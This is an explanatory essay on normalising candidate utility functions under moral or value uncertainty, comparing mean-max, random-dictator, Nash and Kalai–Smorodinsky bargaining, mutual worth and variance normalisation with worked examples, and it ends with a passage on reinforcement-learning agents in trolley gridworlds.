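Armstrong regards this asymmetry as acceptable, even desirable. He compares a function V₁, which ranks one world above all the others and the rest equally, with a function V₂, which ranks one world below all the others. With 101 worlds, the gap between the special world and the rest after normalisation is about 1 under V₁ and 101 under V₂. But V₂'s greater weight can only exclude a single world, whereas V₁ excludes all worlds but one when it prevails. In this sense, he argues, the two have a comparable ability to narrow down the outcome.

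A commenter on *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* reached a similar view by considering how a maximiser picks an action. With ten hypotheses, up to a tenth of the possible actions can safely be rated extremely bad under each, because many actions remain, but rating even one action extremely good is unsafe because the maximiser will then take it. The commenter therefore suggested drawing about nine actions at random and setting the worst of them to 0 and the best of all actions to 1, so that the scale does not depend on how bad the very worst actions are.

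This is a good argument for letting a candidate exclude a few outcomes when the others lose little by it. It does not show that the weight should grow as the excluded outcomes become rarer. In the smiling worlds, a weight of half a per cent on a mild distaste stops the system at 94 smiles, for reasons unrelated to how strongly anybody feels it. The threshold weight also depends on worlds that neither preference would lead to. If the modeller lists only worlds with at least 50 smiles, the normaliser of U₁ falls to 50, the normaliser of U₂ rises to 42/51, and the threshold quadruples to about 0.016.

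### What counts as a random policy

The four-policy example shows how far the average depends on the list of policies. With A, B, C and D, the average is 5.5 under u and 4.75 under v. The normalisers are therefore 4.5 and 5.25, the ratio r = N(u)/N(v) is about 0.86, and the system chooses C. Listing a policy twice, or leaving one out, changes both averages:

| List of policies | N(u) | N(v) | r | Choice |
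|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 4.5 | 5.25 | 0.86 | C |
| A twice | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0.62 | A |
| B twice | 4 | 5.2 | 0.77 | B |
| C twice | 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.14 | C |
| D left out | 2.67 | 4.33 | 0.62 | A |

The system chooses whichever of the three serious policies the modeller lists twice, even though the duplicate adds no new option. Listing A twice moves the average under u towards its maximum, which shrinks N(u) and gives u more weight, and moves the average under v away from its maximum. Anyone who could influence how a system describes its options could therefore steer it by splitting one option into two.

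Removing duplicates before taking the average requires knowing which options are separate, and *Best utility normalisation method to date* describes several cases in which this is unclear. In one, a system does A if it outputs "A", does B′ if it outputs "B′", and does nothing if it outputs anything else. Random typing produces "A" more often because it is shorter, but that seems a poor reason to say that a random policy does A more often than B′. A policy drawn at random from the three outcomes does each a third of the time. If the policy is drawn from all possible outputs instead, it almost always does nothing, so the average is close to the utility of doing nothing.

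Branching raises a similar difficulty. Suppose option A leads to twenty further choices and option B leads to none. A random policy takes B with probability 1/21 if it chooses uniformly among complete paths, but with probability 1/2 if it chooses uniformly at the first step. Infinite sets of options are harder still. No distribution gives every whole number the same probability, and for a continuous quantity the average depends on how one measures it. Drawing the side of a square uniformly between 0 and 1 metre gives an average area of a third of a square metre, whereas drawing the area uniformly between 0 and 1 square metre gives a half.

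A modeller could settle all these cases by assigning each policy a probability, but those probabilities would then set the exchange rate between the candidates. Armstrong's more fundamental complaint is that a random policy includes options that are not sensible under any candidate. Policy D is one of them, and the last row of the table shows that removing it switches the choice from C to A.

### The random dictator

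In place of a random policy, Armstrong proposes a lottery over the policies that are best under some candidate. Draw a candidate at random, with a probability equal to its credence, and follow its best policy. In voting theory this procedure has the name "random dictator". If π₁, …, πₙ are the best policies under candidates u₁, …, uₙ, with credences p₁, …, pₙ, the lottery is

π_rd = p₁·π₁ + … + pₙ·πₙ,

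and random-dictator normalisation divides each candidate by

N(uᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ) − uᵢ(π_rd).

The system uses the lottery only to set the scale, then maximises the credence-weighted sum of the normalised functions as before. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* had already suggested measuring from the preferred policy of a random theory instead of a uniformly random policy.

Writing out the lottery shows what the normaliser measures:

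N(uᵢ) = p₁·[uᵢ(πᵢ) − uᵢ(π₁)] + … + pₙ·[uᵢ(πᵢ) − uᵢ(πₙ)].

Each bracket is the loss under uᵢ when the system follows another candidate's best policy, and the bracket for uᵢ itself is zero. The normaliser is the average of these losses. This also improves on the story about an agent that gives up utility to learn its utility function. The agent now knows the candidates, and it gives up utility to avoid acting on a guess about which one is right.

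In the four-policy example, the lottery gives A and C a probability of one half each. Its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 under u and ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6 under v. The normalisers are therefore 10 − 7 = 3 and 10 − 6 = 4, so r is 0.75 and the system chooses B. Deleting D or listing any policy twice does not change the lottery, so the system still chooses B.

This insulation from hopeless options is the rule's main advantage. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether animals matter morally. He has three serious applications and a fourth that proposes to research migraines by injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. On either theory, the fourth is worse than one of the serious applications. They find it very plausible that the fourth application should not affect Abdullah's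 choice.

With two equally likely candidates, random-dictator normalisation always gives the candidates' favourite policies the same score. Moving from v's favourite to u's gains u(π_u) − u(π_v) under u, which is twice N(u), and loses twice N(v) under v. After normalisation the gain and the loss are both 2, so they cancel. The decision depends on whether some compromise scores higher than the two favourites, as B does with 11.75 against 11.5.

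Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, derived a related rule for people who share society's resources. The rule weights each person's utility by the inverse of the highest utility they could get from those resources. If everyone has zero utility when somebody else takes everything, every such dictatorship scores 1.

A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date* worried that a random-dictator lottery never picks an option that is everyone's second choice. Armstrong replied that this is a fault of using the lottery to decide, and that using it to normalise avoids the problem. Suppose each of n equally likely candidates gives utility 1 to its own favourite, ½ to a shared second choice and 0 to everything else. The lottery is worth 1/n to each candidate, so all the normalisers are equal and the system can add the utilities. Each favourite scores 1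 and the shared second choice scores n/2, so the second choice wins when there are three or more candidates.

Mean-max normalisation is a limiting case of random-dictator normalisation. Suppose we add a candidate that is indifferent between all policies and chooses uniformly when it is the dictator. As its share of the credence grows, the lottery approaches a random policy and the normalisers of the other candidates approach their mean-max values. We then face the whole problem of defining a random policy again, so it is better to leave indifferent candidates out of the lottery.

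The system's choice may be worse than the lottery under one candidate. In the four-policy example, B is worth 5 under v, while the lottery is worth 6. The system still chooses B because B's gain of a third of a normalised unit under u outweighs the loss of a quarter under v. This may be acceptable when the candidates are hypotheses about one person's values, since that person gains on balance if the scale is right. If the candidates represent two people's values, the person who loses would have a reason to insist on the lottery.

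### Why likely candidates gain twice

Armstrong noticed that the rule favours candidates that already have high credence. If u has a credence of 9/10, the lottery usually follows the best policy under u, so it is close to optimal under u and N(u) is small. Dividing u by a small number gives it more weight, and the sum then also multiplies it by 9/10. Armstrong calls this "double counting, or the rich get richer".

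With two candidates, we can work out the size of the effect exactly. Let p and q be the credences of u and v, let G be the gap between the two favourite policies under u, and let H be the gap under v. The lottery follows v's favourite with probability q, so N(u) = q·G, and likewise N(v) = p·H. The weighted sum is therefore

p·u/(q·G) + q·v/(p·H).

The relative weight of u is (p/q)² times what it would be if we divided by G and H alone. Odds of 9 to 1 become weights of 81 to 1, and odds of 99 to 1 become 9,801 to 1. A system that is 99% sure of one candidate would almost ignore the other, even where the other assigns a large loss.

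Double counting credence also affects the system's choices near even odds. In the four-policy example, the system chooses the compromise, B, only when its credence in u is between about 49.2% and 51.5%. If it counted credence once, this range would be about twice as wide, from 48.4% to 52.9%, so double counting makes the system abandon B on about half as much evidence. Both ranges are narrow because B is only slightly better than a mixture of A and C.

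Similar candidates reinforce each other in the same way. Armstrong considers ten equally likely candidates, nine of which roughly agree. If the nine agree completely, normalisation raises their combined weight from 9 to 81 times that of the tenth. A third candidate can also upset the balance between exact opposites. If u and −u are the only candidates and are equally likely, their normalisers are equal. Adding a candidate whose best policy is good under u makes N(u) smaller than N(−u), so u gains weight relative to −u without any new evidence about u.

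Armstrong suggested replacing each credence by its square root. If we do this in both the lottery and the sum, double counting brings the odds between two candidates back to 9 to 1. But the weights can then jump when two almost identical utility functions become identical. Suppose that u and v each have a credence of one half, and that the designers split u into two almost identical versions with a credence of one quarter each. The square roots for the two versions add up to 1, while the square root for v is about 0.71. After double counting, the two versions together have twice the weight of v. If the versions become identical and the designers merge them, u and v have equal weight again. Under the original rule the split makes no difference, because both versions have the same best policy. Armstrong reports that every obvious repair has trouble with continuity, either here or as a credence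 approaches zero, and says he is unsure how much double counting matters.

A value-learning system's credences should come from evidence, and squaring the odds amounts to using all that evidence twice. It would be hard to defend such a rule on the strength of its well-behaved lower reference alone.

One might instead measure from the policy that the system actually follows. This would fit the story about information even better, because an unsure agent follows the best compromise it can find, and the gap is what it loses through not knowing. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed this, but withdrew the argument for it after realising that doing well under the chosen policy gives a candidate more weight. In the four-policy example, suppose the system starts from B, the compromise. The gap is 2 under u and 5 under v, so r is 0.4 and the system moves to A. The gap under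 u is then zero, so u has unlimited weight and the system stays at A. It would also stay at C if it started there, for the same reason.

Another weakness of the random dictator is that its result can depend on whether a system combines all its candidates at once or merges some of them first, which one commenter wanted to avoid. If we merge u and v first, the merged function's favourite is B, so the lottery that a third candidate faces contains B instead of A and C.

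### Ties and submitted policies

Random-dictator normalisation fails when N(uᵢ) is zero, because it divides by N(uᵢ). This happens when the lottery is optimal under uᵢ, so every other candidate's best policy is also a best policy under uᵢ. In this case, Armstrong gives uᵢ absolute priority. The system must choose a policy that is best under uᵢ, and it uses the other candidates to choose among those policies. He points out that the set of such policies is quite large, since it contains every candidate's best policy.

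But the set may leave out a valuable compromise. Let v and w be two candidates with almost all the credence between them, and let u have the remainder:

| Policy | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| W | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 9.999 | 9 | 9 |

Policies V and W are both optimal under u, so N(u) is zero and the system must choose between them. It cannot take the compromise, which is nearly ideal under v and w, because the compromise loses 0.001 under u, a candidate with negligible credence. If u rated V slightly below W, N(u) would be tiny instead of zero, and u would still have an enormous weight.

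Ties for the best policy can make the random-dictator normaliser ambiguous even when no normaliser is zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the lottery is not well defined if a theory is indifferent between several top options that the other theories rank differently. Suppose we add a policy G to the four-policy example, worth 10 under u and 0 under v. Nobody would choose G, because A is as good under u and better under v. But if the lottery uses G as the best policy under u, the lottery's value under v falls from 6 to 5. N(v) then rises to 5, r falls to 0.6, and the system switches from B to A. The claim that hopeless options cannot affect the random dictator therefore needs a rule for breaking ties. Excluding weakly dominated policies, such as G, would be enough in this case.

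An advocate for one of the candidates might also manipulate the lottery. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date* observed that if the parties choose which policy to submit, each may sacrifice a little of its own utility to make the lottery worse for the others. Suppose the four-policy example contains a policy H worth 9.5 under u and −6 under v. If u's advocate submits A, the true favourite, the system chooses B. If the advocate submits H, N(u) rises slightly to 3.25 and N(v) doubles to 8. The ratio r is then about 0.41 and the system chooses A, which gives the advocate 10 instead of 8. Two advocates might also agree to submit the same policy. When the lottery decides the outcome, neither tactic helps, because an advocate can do no better than to name the true favourite. Using the lottery as a scale removes that protection, but a system can restore it by computing the best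 policies itself, so long as it has the right utility functions.

### Default points in bargaining

Economists who study bargaining also measure gains from a lower reference. They call it the default point or disagreement point, and it represents what happens if the parties fail to agree. Three solutions use it in different ways:

- **Nash** maximises the product of the parties' gains over the default. In the version for unequal credences, the system raises each gain to the power of the credence before multiplying.
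- **Kalai–Smorodinsky** divides each party's gain by the most that party could gain, then maximises the smallest of the resulting shares.
- **Mutual worth**, Armstrong's own proposal, divides by the gap between the default and the outcome the party would get if it controlled every decision, then maximises the sum.

Mutual worth thus has the same form as mean-max and the random dictator, but with the default as its lower reference. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the mutual-worth normaliser as what a party would pay to take control from the default. Armstrong designed mutual worth to reflect power. In his example, a galactic republic meets a slug that owns one leaf. The republic can gain only a leaf and the slug can gain a galaxy, so the republic's normaliser is far smaller and its preferences receive almost all the weight.

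The default matters greatly. If it is D in the four-policy example, there is plenty to gain under both candidates. If it is B, no other policy or lottery improves on it under both. With lotteries allowed, the three solutions give:

| Default | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Mutual worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 30% B, 70% C | 59% B, 41% C | C |
| B | B | B | A |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions never leave a party below the default, but mutual worth can. When the default is B, for example, mutual worth selects A, because the possible gain is only 2 under u and 5 under v. Armstrong accepts such losses, arguing that a party unsure of whom it will meet can expect to win more from these deals than it loses. Commenters doubted this, noting that if two traders value resources linearly and one owns slightly more, that trader has slightly less to gain, so it gets the larger weight and takes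 everything.

For candidate utility functions inside one system, there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge possible defaults by the results they give. They consider the point where every theory gets its worst available result, the random-dictator lottery, and an outside standard such as doing nothing. If the default takes the worst value over all policies, D affects it, and the Nash solution is the 30–70 lottery in the table. If it takes the worst value over only the unbeaten policies, the Nash solution becomes 80% B and 20% C. They count this sensitivity to D as a reason to prefer the narrower set.

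Where the parties are people, the choice of default can also reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by Diffractor, examines a solution in which each side chooses its fallback to influence the bargain that follows. If one player acquires an option that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor proposes a default in which each side's fallback is its best response to the other's, chosen without regard to the later bargain, so each side would carry out its fallback if talks failed. But there are usually many such defaults, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them.

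A fixed default does not stop people from lying about their preferences either. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, shows that a party who knows everyone's preferences can force any admissible outcome under all three solutions. For Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, an outcome is admissible if it is better than the default for both sides. The liar understates the value of every other admissible outcome until only the desired one remains admissible. In the four-policy example with D as the default, u's advocate could claim that C is worth −10. The Nash solution is then B, whose true value under u is 8, compared with 5.2 for the lottery between B and C. If both sides lie this way, they usually end up at the default.

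### Letting the outcome set the scale

Nash bargaining looks different from normalisation because it multiplies gains instead of adding them, but it also selects a scale. Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, each weighted by its credence. A small change in the outcome alters that sum by

p·Δu/[u(x) − u(d)] + q·Δv/[v(x) − v(d)],

where x is the chosen outcome and d is the default. At the Nash solution, no available change makes this positive. The solution therefore also maximises a weighted sum with N(u) = u(x) − u(d), the gap from the default up to the outcome itself. A candidate that does well has a larger normaliser and so gets less weight, which is the reverse of the self-reinforcement that arises when we measure from the chosen policy up to the best one.

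Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, uses this fact to argue for Nash bargaining. He separates three quantities used to combine people's utilities: each person's weight (how much they count), zero point and unit. A utilitarian, who maximises the average utility, needs the weights and units, while an egalitarian, who maximises the lowest utility, needs the zeros and units. Garrabrant has some idea of how to find the weights and zeros, but none of how to find the units directly.

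He then shows that the weights and zeros are enough, provided that lotteries are available and everyone can get more than zero at once. He takes the outcome that maximises the weighted sum of logarithms and rescales each person's utility to equal 1 there. On this scale no outcome has an average above 1, since a small step towards it would have raised the sum of logarithms. So nobody can get more than 1 unless somebody else gets less than 1. The utilitarian and the egalitarian therefore both endorse the outcome that maximises the sum.

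In the four-policy example with D as the default, the chosen lottery gains 5.2 under u and 6.5 under v. Dividing by these gains gives r = 0.8, at which the utilitarian is indifferent between B, C and every mixture of them. The egalitarian picks the mixture that gives each candidate a normalised gain of 1.

This approach avoids double counting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if there are only two options, and each theory's default is the one it prefers less, Nash bargaining gives each theory's favourite a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Splitting a theory into two identical copies changes nothing, because Nash bargaining raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence and multiplies the results, so the copies' credences add up to the original credence.

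The drawback is that bargaining solutions can rank a lottery above each of its possible outcomes. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, finds that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is compatible with the standard axioms of rational choice. Under those axioms, an agent cannot do strictly better by randomising between two actions than by taking the better one. In the example, Nash bargaining ranks the 30–70 lottery above both B and C. Garrabrant accepts this ranking and rejects the axioms, because randomising can be fair to the parties.

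Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less willing to accept it for a single person's moral uncertainty. They imagine James, who can split his charity budget between poverty and animal welfare. Nash bargaining can justify splitting the money, but by its standard, tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving the whole sum to one cause is just as good. People who want to split the money rarely want to toss the coin. If they are hedging, it is against a bad result, and the coin guarantees one under one theory or the other.

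Their other objection concerns how much of life to put into one decision. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. A total utilitarian theory regards the choice about money as far more important, and a common-sense theory regards the choice about killing as far more important. The combined values, with the total utilitarian theory first, are:

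| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under Nash bargaining, if Jenny treats the two choices together, she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is nearly ideal under both theories. If she treats them separately, she tosses a fair coin for each. Random-dictator normalisation is open to the same objection, since the favourites of two equally likely candidates always tie when they are the only options. Applied to all four combinations at once, it divides both theories' utilities by 10 and also selects the outcome worth 9 to each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer maximising expected value on a common scale to Nash bargaining, partly because no one can put every choice in a lifetime into one model.

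## Variance normalisation, an equal spread across all options

Variance normalisation looks at how widely a candidate's values are spread over all the options, where the earlier rules look at the gap between two reference outcomes. Its normaliser is the standard deviation,

N(u) = √(mean of [u(π) − mean u]²),

so every candidate has a variance of 1 after division. The mean-difference rule is a close relative that divides by the average gap between two options drawn at random. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose both in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, and tentatively conclude that variance is the best of the rules that use only the statistics of a candidate's values.

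In the four-policy example, u takes the values 10, 8, 4 and 0, with a mean of 5.5. The squared distances from the mean are 20.25, 6.25, 2.25 and 30.25. They average 14.75, so the standard deviation is about 3.84. The same steps give about 3.27 for v. The ratio r is therefore about 1.17, and the system chooses C.

### What equal say rules out

The argument for variance normalisation rests on the principle of equal say, which is motivated by neutrality between theories. If someone is nearly certain of a theory, whichever it is, she should not generally end up doing things that are very bad by its standard. Exponential utilitarianism violated this condition in the first section. A view that forbids any lie unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives would also violate it, even with only a millionth of her credence, if she scaled the view to give a life the same value as utilitarianism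 does.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Sepielli each argued that the zero-one rule is arbitrary by pointing to an equally simple alternative. Sen's amounts to dividing by the gap between the average option and the worst, and Sepielli's is mean-max. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both because each can scale a utility function and its negative differently. Armstrong defended this asymmetry with the smiling worlds example, but the three see no reason to treat rare disasters differently from rare triumphs.

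Min-max treats mirror images alike, so rejecting it takes another argument. In the example given, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Under min-max, lying is as bad by the absolutist standard as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is by the utilitarian one, so she should tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

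The trouble is that absolutism puts almost every option at one of two levels, while most options under the utilitarian theory lie close together, far from its extremes. An invented case with 1,000 options shows how much this matters. Under a two-level theory, half the options are worth 1 and half are worth 0. Under a theory with outliers, one option is worth 100, one is worth −100, and the other 998 are divided equally between 0.5 and −0.5. Suppose a decision involves two ordinary options that differ by 1 under each theory, in opposite directions. The last column gives the odds that the agent must assign to the theory with outliers before it prevails:

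| Rule | N, two levels | N, outliers | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 1 | 200 | 200 to 1 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 to 1 |
| Mean difference | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 to 1 |

Variance does much better than min-max here, but the two outliers still supply almost 99% of the variance because the rule squares their distance from the mean. The mean-difference rule doesn't square distances, so the outliers affect it least. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord found that the two rules gave very similar results in the cases they drew, and had no clear intuition about which was right.

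Armstrong defines min-max over the policies available to the agent. Sophie's case is also less damaging to this version, because she cannot bring about ten billion lives of any kind. Her lie is one of many she could tell, so it would account for only part of the absolutist theory's range.

### Two formal arguments

The first formal argument starts from a theory that values all options equally and so has no influence on any decision. We might therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory, and rescale all theories until these distances are equal.

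With two options, we can plot a theory as a point whose coordinates are the values of the options. The uniform theories form a diagonal line. A theory that assigns −4 and 1 has a mean of −1.5, and the nearest point on the line is (−1.5, −1.5). The distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.54. With n options, the nearest uniform theory again gives every option the mean value m, and the distance is

√([u₁ − m]² + … + [uₙ − m]²) = √n × the standard deviation.

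The factor √n is the same for every theory, so equalising the distances means equalising the standard deviations. Statisticians do the same when they convert measurements in different units to standard scores.

This argument uses ordinary straight-line distance, and other measures of distance lead to other rules. Adding up the differences along each coordinate leads to dividing by the average distance from the median option, while taking only the largest difference leads to min-max. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that straight-line distance is not obviously correct, but point out that it is the only one of this family that treats all directions in the space alike. That property is mathematically attractive but has little bearing on influence. The argument does rule out mean-max, which does not correspond to any distance of this kind.

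The second argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one more vote changes the result of an election when we know nothing about the other votes. Here the extra vote is a tiny amount of credence in a theory u. It can change the decision if two options, A and B, are almost tied at the top. The wider the gap between A and B under u, the more near-ties the extra credence can tip, so

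chance of tipping the pair ∝ |u(A) − u(B)|.

If every theory should have the same chance of changing the decision, we average this over all pairs and arrive at the mean-difference rule. But how much a change matters under u also depends on how much better the new choice is. That improvement is again |u(A) − u(B)|, so

expected gain from the extra credence ∝ [u(A) − u(B)]².

The average of this square over all pairs is twice the variance. A rule therefore gives every theory the same expected gain only if it gives them all the same variance. In the proof, the gain is measured in the normalised unit itself, so the result is that variance normalisation is the only rule that is fair by its own scale.

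Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour variance because it is the only rule that both arguments support, and because they think it follows from the most natural version of each. Each version includes a choice that a critic could make differently. The second argument also assumes complete ignorance about the rival theories. That assumption suits a rule meant to hold for all decision-makers, but a value-learning system knows its candidate utility functions. Two functions with equal influence on average across all possible rivals can have very unequal influence over the decision the system actually faces.

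### Which options count

We can't calculate a spread without deciding how much each option counts. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord weight the options by the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before seeing any evidence. These never change. If the weights were instead the agent's own credences that it will take each option, they would change with every decision and discovery, and so would the exchange rate between theories. An agent might then take an option knowing that it would regret the choice as soon as it had made it. However, two people with different priors may get different exchange rates between the same two theories, and in an AI system the designers would have to supply the prior.

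They also average over decisions. A narrow rule recomputes the spread for each set of options the agent meets. A broad rule computes the variance within each set the agent might face, then averages these variances using the prior. One reason to prefer the broad version is that every narrow rule based on statistics of this kind can lead an agent round in a circle. Suppose the agent has credences of 0.4 in R and 0.3 in each of S and T:

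| Option | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow rule sets the utility gap between them to the same size under every theory, so the option with more credence behind it wins. The second option beats the first by 0.7 to 0.3, the third beats the second by the same margin, and the first beats the third by 0.6 to 0.4.

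A broad rule, which normalises over all possible options, also lets the stakes of a choice differ between theories. A choice about whether to lie may be trivial under utilitarianism and grave under a Kantian theory, but a narrow rule, which normalises over only the options at hand, would give it equal stakes under both. To apply a broad rule, the agent must know roughly where its present options lie among all the options it could ever have had. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that they are offering a criterion of what is right and that a practical procedure is a separate matter, but the designer of an AI system needs a practical procedure.

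A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* argued that variance is practical because a system can estimate it by sampling. A random sample will almost never contain the very best or worst of a vast number of policies, but it will usually show the spread fairly well. Sampling fails when rare options account for most of the spread. In the 1,000-option case, a sample of 100 misses both outliers about 81% of the time, and the system then estimates a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 4.5.

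Listing an option twice also affects the variance. Brandl (2020) proves in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* that, for groups of people and given a monotonicity condition, the only way to ignore redundant actions is to add zero-one normalised utilities and average people's beliefs. The effect is mild in the four-policy example, where r lies between 0.97 and 1.31 depending on which policy the modeller lists twice, and the system always chooses C. The modeller would have to list C six times to make the system switch to B. Under mean-max, one duplicate of A or B was enough to change the choice.

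The hopeless policy D does more damage:

| Rule | r with D | r without D |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Distance from the median | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Mean difference | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Variance | 1.17 | 0.76 |

Under all four rules, the system chooses C when D is on the list and B when D is not. The rules give different weights to extreme options, but all of them include D when measuring the spread of u, and D is by far the worst policy under u.

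### When exaggeration pays

Variance normalisation is also attractive when people report their own preferences. Cotton-Barratt argued in a 2013 paper that it resists exaggeration if people do not know what the others want. Armstrong mentions the result in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* but admits that he did not fully understand it. The pairwise reasoning behind the voting argument is one way to see why it should hold.

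Suppose an advocate for u submits a different function, w. The chance that w changes the choice between two options depends on the gap between them under w, but the advocate's benefit depends on the gap under u. Averaged over all pairs, the expected benefit is proportional to the covariance of w and u, which measures how closely they rise and fall together. Variance normalisation rescales w to have a variance of 1. Among all functions with that variance, the rescaled u has the highest covariance with u, so the advocate does best by submitting u.

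Under min-max, the advocate can choose any w that stays between 0 and 1. The covariance is highest if w is 1 for every option above the average of u and 0 for every option below it. The decision theorist Abram Demski describes the same incentive in *comparing utilities*. Voters who score options on a fixed scale do best to give full marks to everything above some threshold and none to everything below it. If they cannot lie, they have a reason to change their own preferences to be that black-and-white. The mean-difference rule also rewards two-level reports, because it fixes only the average gap between options' utilities, and the advocate can use all of the allowed difference to separate the options into the two most useful groups.

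For u in the four-policy example, the best two-level report assigns 1 to A and B and 0 to C and D. Against an unknown rival, this report raises the advocate's expected benefit by about 19% under min-max normalisation and lowers it by about 9% under variance normalisation.

An advocate who does know the rival's utility function, v, can gain by lying. If the advocate reports u honestly, the system chooses C under both rules, which is worth 4 to the advocate. If the advocate submits the two-level report instead and v is reported honestly, the system chooses B under both rules, which is worth 8. Variance normalisation does not protect the rival from this. No alternative could protect an advocate's opponents in every case either, because a rule that respects unanimous preferences and is immune to lying must make one candidate a dictator.

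Demski says that Cotton-Barratt's result assumes shared beliefs about how probable the outcomes are. Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist, warned him that real voters do not share such beliefs and that this leads to particularly bad strategic voting. Demski did not follow the whole argument but came to think that a fixed range was probably better in practice. Inside a single system, the candidate utility functions do not act strategically, so the risk depends on whether the people who supply the data know enough about the system's other candidates to exploit them.

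### The colour of a star

Armstrong considers it a "big worry" that variance and mean-difference normalisation fail the test of irrelevant details. This failure can reverse a decision, as in the following example. A system will be in world X or Y, each with probability ½, and will learn which before it acts. In X it has two options, one worth 1 under u and 0 under v, the other worth 0 under u and 1 under v. In Y it has two options, worth 1 and 0 under v and both worth the same under u. The system has credence 0.45 in u and 0.55 in v.

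There are four policies, one for each combination of choices. Under u, a policy is worth ½ or 0, depending on what it does in X, so the standard deviation is 0.25. Under v, each world contributes a variance of 0.0625. The total is 0.125, and the standard deviation is about 0.354. In world X, the system therefore compares

0.45 × 0.5/0.25 = 0.90 for u with 0.55 × 0.5/0.354 ≈ 0.78 for v,

and it follows u.

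Now suppose that in world Y the system also observes the colour of a distant star, which is equally likely to be any of four shades. Neither candidate utility function depends on the shade, but a policy must now specify a choice for each one, so there are 32 policies instead of four. A random policy will usually choose well for some shades and badly for others, so its value under v varies less. World Y now contributes a variance of only 0.0156, and the standard deviation of v falls to about 0.280. The figure for v in world X rises to 0.55 × 0.5/0.280 ≈ 0.98, and the system follows v.

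With two shades, u is barely ahead, by 0.900 to 0.898, and three are enough to reverse the decision. Under min-max normalisation, u is ahead however many shades there are, because u always has a range of ½ and v a range of 1.

The reversal happens because a case contributes variance in proportion to the square of its probability. One case with probability ½ contributes in proportion to ¼, while four cases with probability ⅛ each together contribute in proportion to 4 × 1/64 = 1/16. If world X did not exist and the star were all the system could learn, the extra shades would shrink every candidate's standard deviation by the same factor and leave the relative weights unchanged. So variance normalisation passes the weak form of the test but fails the strong one, while the mean-difference rule fails both. In the four-policy example, splitting the world into ever more shades would move the mean-difference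 rule's r from 1.26 towards the variance rule's 1.17.

A broad rule avoids the problem by computing the variance within each situation and then averaging, so each situation counts in proportion to its probability, not its probability squared. In the example, the average variance is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 under u and 0.25 under v. Dividing Y into shades changes neither figure, so the system follows u either way. Armstrong's objection therefore applies to variance across whole policies, and a system can avoid it by treating each decision separately. But the system then needs an estimate of how often each decision will arise, which may depend on its earlier actions.

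### Trolley problems on a grid

That dependence became a practical matter in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), in which Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained agents to act under moral uncertainty. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their agents moved about a small grid on which a runaway trolley was heading for a group of X people, with X varying from 1 to 10. An agent could let the trolley run on, or stand on a switch that diverted it towards a bystander. In other versions, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, though in some of these it first had to lie to a guard.

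Each agent divided its credence between a utilitarian theory, which counted everybody harmed, and a deontological theory, which counted only harm that the agent caused. When Ecoffet and Lehman added the two theories' values without rescaling them, multiplying the deontological values by ten changed the agents' decisions. They also rejected drawing a theory at random for each decision. If a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet forever, an agent that draws often enough will eventually do it.

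Their first method, Nash voting, trains a separate learner for each theory. Each learner has the same budget, which it spends on votes for or against actions at every step. The system multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. Credences scale the votes rather than the budgets because votes have a quadratic cost, so a theory whose budget depended on its credence could gain influence by being split in two. For example, with budgets of 0.4 for deontology and 0.6 for utilitarianism, deontology could buy a vote of √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and would lose to utilitarianism's √0.6 ≈ 0.77. If deontology were split into two variants with budgets of 0.2 each, they could together buy 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 and win.

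Nash voting has two flaws, which Ecoffet and Lehman call stakes insensitivity and no compromise. Both arise because a learner facing a single decision has no reason to save its voting budget, so it spends everything on its favourite action, however slight its preference. The theory with more credence then always wins, whether one person is on the track or ten, and a good second choice never gets a vote.

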